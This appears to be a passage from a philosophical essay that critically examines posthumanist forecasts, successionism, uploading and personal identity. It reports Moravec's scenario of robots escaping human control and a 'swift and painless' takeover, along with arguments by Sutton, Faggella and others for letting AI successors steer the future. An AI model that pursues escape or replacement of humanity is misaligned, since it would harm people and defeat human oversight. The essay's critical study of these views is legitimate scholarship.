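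The evidence for the law is thin. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports that nobody kept Maes's data, so we cannot check how many people she included or how she interpreted vague dates. The posthumanists' later forecasts fit the law poorly. Kurzweil and Moravec both turned 70 in 2018. Kurzweil will be 97 in 2045, and Moravec will be at least 81 when the human-class robots he forecast are due. But Kurzweil, who according to Krüger has taken 150 vitamin pills a day, may well expect to reach 97. He could still fit a looser pattern, in which people expect rescue within their own lifetimes.

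Armstrong and Sotala tested the law on a collection of 257 predictions about human-level AI, of which 95 gave a date. (Krüger treats all 257 as dated.) They could estimate when the predictor would die for 55 of the dated predictions. Only 12 of those dates, or 22 per cent, fell within five years of the expected death. If the dates had been spread evenly from thirty years before the expected death to thirty years after it, about 18 per cent would have fallen that close.

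A second check used a revised version of the same data. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* removed duplicates, survey results and some other entries, and added a few new predictions, for a total of 65. If everyone had predicted that AI would arrive in the year they turned eighty, older people would have predicted fewer years until AI, and the correlation between age and years until AI would have been −1. The actual correlation was −0.017, practically zero.

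This does not refute Maes, because her colleagues were predicting uploading rather than human-level AI. AI Impacts points out that uploading could save a person from death fairly directly, but human-level AI would not. Wishful thinking might therefore affect forecasts of uploading much more. The promise of a long life depends on those forecasts, and nobody seems to have tested them with data that others can check.

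### Always twenty years away

Armstrong and Sotala found more support for another suspicion, that forecasters always put AI about twenty years away. Of the 95 dated predictions, 34 put it 16 to 25 years ahead, and the 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Nick Bostrom, whom Krüger quotes, calls two decades "a sweet spot for prognosticators of radical change". Forecasters who choose such a date make their work look important but are unlikely to be proved wrong during their careers.

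Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts and non-experts made almost identical predictions. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that this was a mistake, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. They had apparently misread a spreadsheet column recording how people reached their predictions as a record of who was an expert. Several people, including Good, Kurzweil and Moravec, were therefore in both groups. Krüger still repeated the finding five years after the correction.

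Armstrong then compared the groups properly, though with very little data. Among researchers working on general AI, 54 per cent of predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47 per cent for futurists, 27 per cent for other AI researchers and 13 per cent for everyone else. So experts differ from outsiders and from one another. For predictions made since 2000, AI Impacts gives a median date of 2033 for researchers working on general AI, 2051 for other AI researchers and 2030 for futurists, though there were only six futurists. AI Impacts also found that people who make public predictions tend to give dates about a decade earlier than similar people who answer surveys, presumably because those who expect something exciting are more likely to announce it.

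If people habitually predict that AI is twenty years away, their forecasts are uninformative but not necessarily wrong. A forecast of this kind made in 2012 predicted AI for 2032, which may turn out to be about right.

### The singularity as salvation

Several scholars argue that the posthumanists' hopes resemble religion in much more than their timing. Krüger argues from history, tracing the belief in accelerating progress partly to the Enlightenment, when Edward Gibbon described progress as "infinitely slow in the beginning" and then increasingly fast. He also traces it to Christian salvation history, in which the past follows God's plan for redeeming humanity and events speed up towards the end. Krüger also links the singularity to the American frontier, which Puritan settlers saw as the edge of the civilised and moral world. After settlers had occupied the West, Americans applied the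 image to science, as Vannevar Bush did in his 1945 report *Science – the Endless Frontier*, a century before Kurzweil's date for the singularity.

The century is probably a coincidence, but the rest is good evidence that the idea had a receptive audience, especially in America. It is weaker evidence of why Kurzweil or Moravec came to believe the idea. Krüger also notes differences from Christianity. The Book of Revelation describes the New Jerusalem in detail, while Vinge and Kurzweil give no precise picture of life after the singularity. In Christian tradition, salvation depends on God's judgement of how people have lived, but the posthumanists offer immortality to everyone alive.

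Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion at Manhattan College, comes closest to addressing the argument about learning and lifespan. *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (Geraci and Robinson, 2019) summarises his account of "Apocalyptic AI", which compares Moravec and Kurzweil with Jewish and Christian texts about the end of the world. Geraci finds that in both, the world is divided in two (into mind and body, for Moravec and Kurzweil), believers feel alienated from it, and they look forward to a glorious new world in which they will have overcome their limitations. According to Geraci, Moravec and others feel alienated because biological minds learn slowly and die.

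The posthumanist argument starts from these two limits, but they are real whether or not anyone feels alienated by them. Many secular plans also contrast a bad present with a better future. Geraci's other comparison is more distinctive, so it is better evidence of borrowing. In Christian tradition, Jesus reigns on earth for a thousand years before its final destruction, and in Apocalyptic AI, technology creates a paradise on earth before machines replace biological life. Moravec's long, comfortable retirement for humans fits this pattern fairly well.

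Drawing on passages from Moravec, Tipler and Kurzweil, the theologian Michael DeLashmutt calls their view "techno-theology" in *A Better Life Through Information Technology?* (2006), meaning that it rests religious hopes on technology. The label fits Tipler most easily, since he says outright that theology is a branch of physics. DeLashmutt thinks Kurzweil reasons that technology must be able to overcome death because we need it to. That would be a bad argument, but Kurzweil also has his law of accelerating returns, which at least starts from data.

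DeLashmutt is more convincing when he distinguishes between postponing death and conquering it. Christians hope that death will be conquered, whereas a machine with a constant hazard rate can only postpone it, however low that rate is.

Kurzweil wrote that the singularity, like the sun, is hard to look at directly. In the eleventh century, Anselm of Canterbury wrote that he could not look directly into the light in which God dwells. According to Krüger, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot finds in Kurzweil's single image an echo of the Christian doctrine that God is beyond description. This resemblance is the weakest evidence of the four, because people compare many things to the sun.

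### What the origin of a belief can tell us

Even if the posthumanists took their hopes from religion, the hopes could still be justified. Johannes Kepler believed that God had designed the solar system according to geometry and musical harmony. This belief led him both to a mistaken theory that the planets' orbits fit between nested geometrical solids and to a correct law relating the size of each orbit to the time a planet takes to complete it. Astronomers could tell which idea was correct only by observing the planets. Likewise, a critic can refute the posthumanist argument only by showing that one of its steps fails.

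The religious reading is still useful when we have to rely on a forecaster's judgement. Suppose we think there is a 20 per cent chance that uploading will be possible by 2045, and an expert then predicts that it will be. If the expert had an 80 per cent chance of predicting this were it true, and a 20 per cent chance were it false, our estimate should rise to 50 per cent. But if the expert's longing to be saved increases the second figure to 60 per cent, our estimate should rise only to 25 per cent.

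We should not apply this discount to everyone who gives an early date. Vinge expected superhuman intelligence soon but thought it might wipe out humanity, and he wrote that he would sometimes be more comfortable viewing it from a thousand years away. Wishful thinking cannot easily explain his dates. AI Impacts suggests testing for wishful thinking more generally by checking whether people who expect AI to be good for society also expect it sooner.

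The promised benefits are more doubtful than the predicted dates. Moravec and Kurzweil could base their dates partly on decades of measurements of computing speed, but there is no similar trend to suggest that whoever controls uploading will offer it to everyone.

Missed dates count against the idea that enough computing power will soon bring human-level machines, since computers passed Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power years ago without reaching human level. But the argument that very large change would follow if artificial minds learned faster, lasted longer and built on their gains doesn't depend on a particular year. An accurate date wouldn't support it much either, because a computer that passed Kurzweil's Turing test in 2029 might still be unable to learn anything lasting from its conversations, and its developer might withdraw it six months later.

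## Can a future that cannot be foreseen be judged good?

If successors change the world in ways that nobody can foresee, nobody can now say that the result will be good. Moravec and several later writers welcome it anyway. Their critics likewise cannot show that an unforeseen result will be bad. Whether the outcome is good depends largely on what successors choose to do, so foreseeing what they could do is not enough to judge it.

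### Judging posthumans before they exist

Roden sees two possible policies. We could "account" for posthumans by working out the ethics of helping to create them, or we could discount them and consider only how technology will affect humans and their modestly enhanced descendants. He thinks discounting is irresponsible, because posthumans would result from our own actions and the stakes would be very high. But accounting may be impossible if posthumans are very unlike us. He calls this dilemma the "posthuman impasse".

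A novelist can simply decide that an imagined future is dreadful, as Charles Stross can in *Accelerando*, where software agents run an economy too fast for any conscious person to follow and pulverise inhabited planets for more "productive" uses. People who met real posthumans could not settle the question that way. Roden says we should not assume that a world of posthumans without humans would be worse than a world of humans without posthumans.

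Roden proposes waiting for the evidence. He denies that posthumans would be incomprehensible in principle, so he thinks people could judge them better once some existed. He concludes that if we have an interest in judging posthumans, we have an interest in making them or becoming them.

He expects critics to invoke the precautionary principle, which puts the burden of proof on anyone proposing something that might cause great harm. He replies that a version strict enough to forbid every uncertain technology would also forbid abandoning technology, whose results are also uncertain. A milder version requires some evidence of harm, but he thinks this evidence will not appear until a technology is close to producing posthumans. He therefore thinks that trying to create posthumans is compatible with reasonable caution.

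But information is useful only if people can act on it. Suppose an attempt is equally likely to produce a good outcome worth 100 or a bad one worth −100. If people can cancel the bad outcome once they have seen it, and lose nothing by doing so, its value becomes 0 and the attempt is worth 50 on average. If they cannot, the attempt is worth 0 on average, however much they learn. Roden defines posthumans as no longer depending on the human system, so humans might be unable to cancel the experiment. His argument is therefore much stronger for small trials that people can stop than for creating posthumans.

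### Mind children

Minsky and Moravec want us to think of intelligent machines as children, whom parents can welcome without knowing what they will do. Minsky admits this leaves a lot to decide, including what our mind-children should know, how many we should make and who should choose their attributes. He thinks no popular ethical system is adequate for even the challenges we already face, partly because traditional ethics treats only individuals as valuable. He would also consider the rights of cultures and sciences. He argues for going ahead because we owe our minds to all the creatures that lived and died during evolution and should not let their work end in "meaningless waste", but that could equally be a reason to keep humanity going.

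Moravec gave more reasons in a 1995 interview for *Wired*, which the science-fiction writer Charles Platt reports in *Superhumanism*. He said the robots would be "a continuation of us" and would no more mean our extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of the previous one. He thought evolution had fitted human brains for villages of up to 200 relatives and friends, not for cities of millions, and he asked whether we really want "more millennia of the same old human soap opera". He also argued that sooner or later a meteor, an incurable disease or a change in the sun would cause a disaster that humans could not survive in their present form.

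Hans Moravec expected the machines to take an interest in us as their past, perhaps enough to re-create our whole civilisation in a simulation. They might also keep many of our values, because they would develop from programs that people wrote. But the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum called Moravec's book *Mind Children* as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*.

The comparison with children leaves out an important difference. Children usually outlive their parents without causing their deaths, but Moravec told Platt that he did not think humanity would last long once machines from space wanted to use the earth. He expected the takeover to be "swift and painless".

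He also said that nobody would impose this progress on people. They could choose whether to buy a robot that cleans the house, then whether to upgrade to one that learns, and so on. But people who buy a cleaning robot have not agreed to let machines escape human control, which happens in his own scenario when a company goes out of business and leaves its robots unsupervised in space.

### Worthy successors

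Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and reward. In *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) describes AI as the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe. He thinks we should embrace it "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton argued that AI or augmented humans will inevitably succeed us. His reasons were that no government or organisation can make humanity agree on how to run the world, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time.

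This argument does not show that succession would be good, and Sutton told Patel that some outcomes could be bad. He was less cautious at an event in Singapore, where he predicted an "unalloyed good", according to *Experience beats knowledge* in NUS News.

Sutton has separate reasons for welcoming succession. He argues that AI would be a great success in humanity's long effort to understand the mind. It would also begin a new stage of the universe, after the formation of stars, planets and life. In this stage, designers who understood intelligence could change it deliberately, whereas living things reproduce without understanding how their offspring work. He says we can choose whether to regard AIs as offspring to be proud of or as strangers. He also thinks people fear change more when they are satisfied with the present, and he considers the present "pretty bad".

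Patel replied that the Nazis were human too, so we shouldn't be comfortable handing power to someone just because they are related to us. A Russian who disliked the tsar in the 1900s would have been wise to ask what kind of change was being proposed. The cosmic argument has a similar weakness, because a later stage of the universe could be worse than an earlier one.

Sutton answered that humans are not entitled to a future that suits them just because they were here first. He also said that change should be voluntary. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that succession is inevitable, since an inevitable change would happen whether or not people agreed to it.

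The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports that Sutton also warned against keeping AI agents in an inferior status. This is a serious moral concern if AIs turn out to have interests of their own. But we could treat them fairly without letting them decide the whole future.

In *A State-Space of Positive Posthuman Futures*, Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, introduces an interview from his series about which posthuman intelligences "deserve to steer the future". His essay "A Worthy Successor" describes the kind he would welcome, one so capable and morally valuable that we would gladly let it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life. He wants it to be conscious and to keep extending its own abilities, which he calls "potentia".

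In September 2025, Faggella held an invitation-only symposium on the idea at the New York Academy of Sciences. Sigal Samuel described it for Vox in *The people who want AI to replace humanity*. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the audience that AI could be just a tool for humans. Faggella said this was probably the only room in the country where most people would disagree with Carson.

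According to Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, Google co-founder Larry Page argued at a party in 2015 that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. The technologist Jaron Lanier says that the few people who hold this belief have great influence.

Faggella's conditions improve on welcoming successors in general, because they would let us reject a successor that felt nothing. But someone would have to check whether a successor met them before handing over control, which is hard without an accepted test for consciousness. A machine that met the conditions at the handover might also redesign itself later so that it no longer did.

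### Power and goodness

Potentia, fast learning and long life are all kinds of power, and power can be used well or badly. Both a nurse and a torturer can use knowledge of what frightens people. A mind that learned a thousand times faster than ours and lived for a thousand years might be wise and kind, but it might also be cruel or feel nothing at all.

A defender could reply that fast learners would learn about ethics too. Some cruelty rests on factual mistakes, such as the belief that animals feel no pain, which better knowledge can correct. But a person can know that an animal is suffering without caring about it.

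The philosopher Toby Ord gives a reason for accepting successors that does not depend on power. In *The End Is Only the Beginning*, published in The American Scholar, the critic Adam Kirsch quotes Ord as saying that he loves humanity for its "capacity to flourish", not because we are *Homo sapiens*. On this view, successors could preserve what is best about us without being human, but only if they flourished. We cannot tell whether they would from how fast they learn or how long they live.

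In *Should The Future Be Human?*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes the successors he would want. They should be conscious and have art, science, philosophy and curiosity, and he would accept them more readily if they were clearly separate individuals. Almost any goal may lead successors to do science, since even a machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would study physics to make them more efficiently, but the same may not be true of art and music.

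Consciousness matters most here, because without it nobody would enjoy the art or the long life. Alexander points out that human consciousness seems closely linked to brain waves, and existing AIs have nothing like them. This is weak evidence against machine consciousness, because a machine might produce consciousness in some other way. Roden adds that a conscious being with no lasting sense of self, the kind Vinge imagined, might be unable to experience its life as going well or badly. We could not then use our usual ideas about autonomy to decide how to treat it.

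### What humans would lose

In *Humanity's End* (2010), the philosopher Nicholas Agar argues against radical enhancement, by which he means improving people's abilities far beyond what is possible for humans now. His main premise is that some experiences and ways of living are valuable for members of one species but not for members of another. A posthuman might have an excellent life by its own standards and still lack much of what makes human lives worth living, such as the relationships and projects that depend on people having roughly similar abilities. Agar does not object to moderate enhancement.

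Agar's argument does not require us to know what posthuman life would be like, because we can have some idea of what humans would lose even if we cannot imagine what posthumans would gain. But the argument does not show that the loss would outweigh the gain. It gives humans a reason to prefer human lives, which will not satisfy someone who thinks we should judge from no particular species' point of view.

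*Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*, a 2003 essay in The New Atlantis by the political scientist Charles Rubin, argues that proponents of posthumanism make the future attractive by describing it in terms of things humans want. But our successors might not want these things. Even the desire for immortality comes from biological limits that they would not have. Rubin asks us to imagine a distant lemur-like ancestor in our world. It would be confused and frightened, and he thinks we would react in much the same way to a world of posthumans.

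Rubin also doubts that our successors would resurrect us out of love or curiosity, because these are human characteristics. He writes that "all bets are off" once humanity has gone, but then suggests that machines are more likely to treat us as prey than as parents, a prediction no safer than the one he doubts.

In *Why I am not a successionist*, Nina Panickssery objects to successionism, the view that we should be glad for AIs to replace us, and she would still object if the AIs were better than us. She would not sterilise or kill her family so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place, and she feels the same way about humanity. She has a preference for her own kind, which she thinks biology has given her, and she resents being told to ignore it. She does not claim that only biological humans have moral value.

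One reader replied that he also has an inborn preference for hurting people who oppose him, and works hard to suppress it. So being natural does not justify a preference. But Panickssery's preference is much easier to defend than the reader's. Most people think parents may care more about their own children than about strangers, as long as they do not harm the strangers. Declining to create a successor does not harm anyone who already exists, except those who needed its help.

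### Replacing a brain one piece at a time

Most of these objections assume that our successors would be someone else. If humans could become the successors, they might keep their lives and gain new abilities. Moravec thinks they could, because he believes a person is a pattern rather than a particular body. Rubin quotes him as saying, "If the pattern is preserved, I am preserved."

According to Platt, Moravec asked his high school classmates to imagine replacing a brain's neurons one at a time with artificial parts that did the same job, and to say when the person would stop being human. In the more elaborate uploading procedure in *Mind Children*, a robot surgeon scans a thin layer of a conscious patient's brain and writes a program that simulates it. The patient can press a button to switch between the real layer and the simulation. When the patient notices no difference, the surgeon removes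 the layer and leaves the simulation connected in its place. The surgeon repeats this layer by layer until the skull is empty.

Chalmers sets out the underlying argument in his paper on the singularity. Suppose doctors replace 1 per cent of someone's brain each month for 100 months. If the person after each operation is the same as the person before it, then the person at the end is the same as the person at the start, because if A is B and B is C, then A is C.

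The logic is valid, but the premise resembles the one behind the ancient sorites paradox. If removing one grain from a heap of sand always leaves a heap, then a single grain must be a heap, which is absurd. So the rule must have an exception, although nobody can say which grain makes the difference. Likewise, a person might gradually cease to exist during Moravec's operation even though we cannot point to the layer whose removal killed them.

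We can also run the argument backwards. Someone who believes that the final machine is not the original person could imagine putting the neurons back one at a time. They could then claim that one neuron can never turn someone else into that person, and conclude that the original brain did not belong to that person either. The same kind of reasoning supports opposite conclusions, so we need some other reason to choose between them.

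Moravec's best reason is that our bodies already replace most of their atoms over time without killing us, so gradual replacement is not always fatal. But the new atoms are of the same kinds as the old ones, and we do not know whether an electronic part could do everything a neuron does, including whatever neurons do to produce consciousness. The patient's button cannot settle this, because if the simulation reproduces behaviour perfectly, the patient will report no difference even if their experience has faded.

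Agar compares the decision to a bet. If a simulation cannot be conscious, uploading kills you. If it can, you gain some abilities, but you might have gained many of them by safer means. He concludes that uploading is irrational. His argument is persuasive for a healthy person with good medical care, but much less so for someone who will otherwise die next week.

The argument from small replacements also depends on each new part doing the same job as the old one. But Minsky's mind-children would be far faster than us, with new abilities and larger memories. Even if a perfect copy of you would be you, you might not survive all these improvements. Rubin compares the improved mind's relationship to the original with an adult's relationship to the baby they cannot remember having been.

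### What would it mean for "us" to live longer?

Derek Parfit argues in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that whether we would be the same person may not matter. In one of his examples, surgeons replace his cells to make him more like Greta Garbo. He clearly survives if they replace only a few, while replacing them all produces someone like Garbo. Parfit thinks that in the cases between, once we knew exactly how much of his body and mind was left, there would be nothing more to discover about whether the result was him.

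Parfit argues that what matters in survival is psychological connection, such as memories, intentions and character traits that persist over time. Suppose surgeons put each half of Parfit's brain into a different body, and both people wake up remembering his life. They cannot both be him, because they are two different people. Yet it would be strange to call this as bad as death, since the operation would have counted as a success if only one half had survived.

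Parfit's view helps Moravec in one way, because if you became Moravec's two copies, one on Earth and one in space, you wouldn't have to work out which was you. Both would have the connections that matter, provided they are conscious.

But these connections come in degrees, which weakens the promise of a very long life. Suppose you lose 2 per cent of your present memories each year. Half are gone after 34 years, and after 500 years about one in 24,000 remains. Each year's self is still closely connected to the next, but the first and last selves share almost no memories. The philosopher David Lewis made a similar point about the biblical Methuselah, who is said to have lived 969 years. If mental connections faded completely within 137 years, a figure Lewis chose arbitrarily, Methuselah would be better described as a series of overlapping people.

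A machine with a perfect memory could avoid this kind of forgetting, but Moravec does not expect successors to keep everything. In a passage Rubin quotes, he writes that "we must die bit by bit" to keep up with competitors, and that our present memories will at best end up in a dusty archive. He says the main benefit of transferring a mind to a machine is that it comforts individual humans for a while. If so, the promise that "we" will live longer means little more than that we will have descendants who began as us. Someone might reasonably want that, but it is much less than most people mean by immortality. If companies build successors from scratch instead of uploading people, the succession itself does not extend any human's life.

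### Choosing without knowing

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul discusses individuals who face similar ignorance. Normally we can decide by imagining each outcome, estimating how good it would be for us, and weighting that estimate by the outcome's probability. This method fails for some experiences, perhaps including becoming a parent, because we cannot know what they are like until we have them, and having them also changes what we want.

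Paul's most memorable example is an offer to become a vampire. All your friends have accepted, and they say they love it. But you cannot imagine what their lives are like, and becoming vampires may have caused them to approve of it. Paul suggests that in such cases we can choose based on whether we want to discover what the new life is like and who we would become.

If this is right, humans could have been wrong to create their successors even if those successors were glad to exist. But Paul's argument is hard to extend to a whole species, because humanity does not make choices as one person does. A few companies might decide for billions of people, and being entitled to gamble with your own life out of curiosity does not entitle you to gamble with other people's.

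Paul's problem concerns choices that we make by imagining our own future experiences. Governments do not usually decide this way. They can ask whether a policy would kill people, or whether those affected have agreed to it, without knowing what anyone's new life would feel like. Some critics reply that even individuals can learn from others, as when someone thinking of having a child looks at surveys of parents. This reply is weaker for posthumans because there are none to survey.

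We can have reasons to favour or oppose succession by posthumans without knowing what their lives would feel like. People who wait can usually go ahead later, but people who have been replaced cannot reverse the decision. This difference is a reason not to be indifferent, even if the unknown benefits and harms seem to cancel out. Indifference would make sense if we could later reverse succession, or if delay were just as hard to reverse.

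Delay can also do harm. Moravec is right that a natural disaster could destroy humanity while it waits, but Ord estimates the total risk of extinction from natural causes at about 1 in 10,000 per century, or about 1 in 100,000 for a ten-year wait. His estimate for all causes is one in six over the next century, but more than half of that comes from AI. The greater harm may be that about 60 million people die each year, some of whom successors might have saved. These deaths are a good reason to work on medicine and avoid needless delay, but a weaker reason to create successors before we know whether they would want to save anyone.

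Caution could also mean changing in small steps. Panickssery would accept very gradual change if each generation endorsed the next. Roden's intermediate beings could tell us what to expect, though like the vampires they might have changed their standards. But if each generation kept 95 per cent of the previous one's values, every generation might approve of its children, and after 40 generations only about 13 per cent of the original values would be left. Human values have already changed greatly in the last thousand years. Our ancestors might well have wanted to prevent this, though few people today wish they had.
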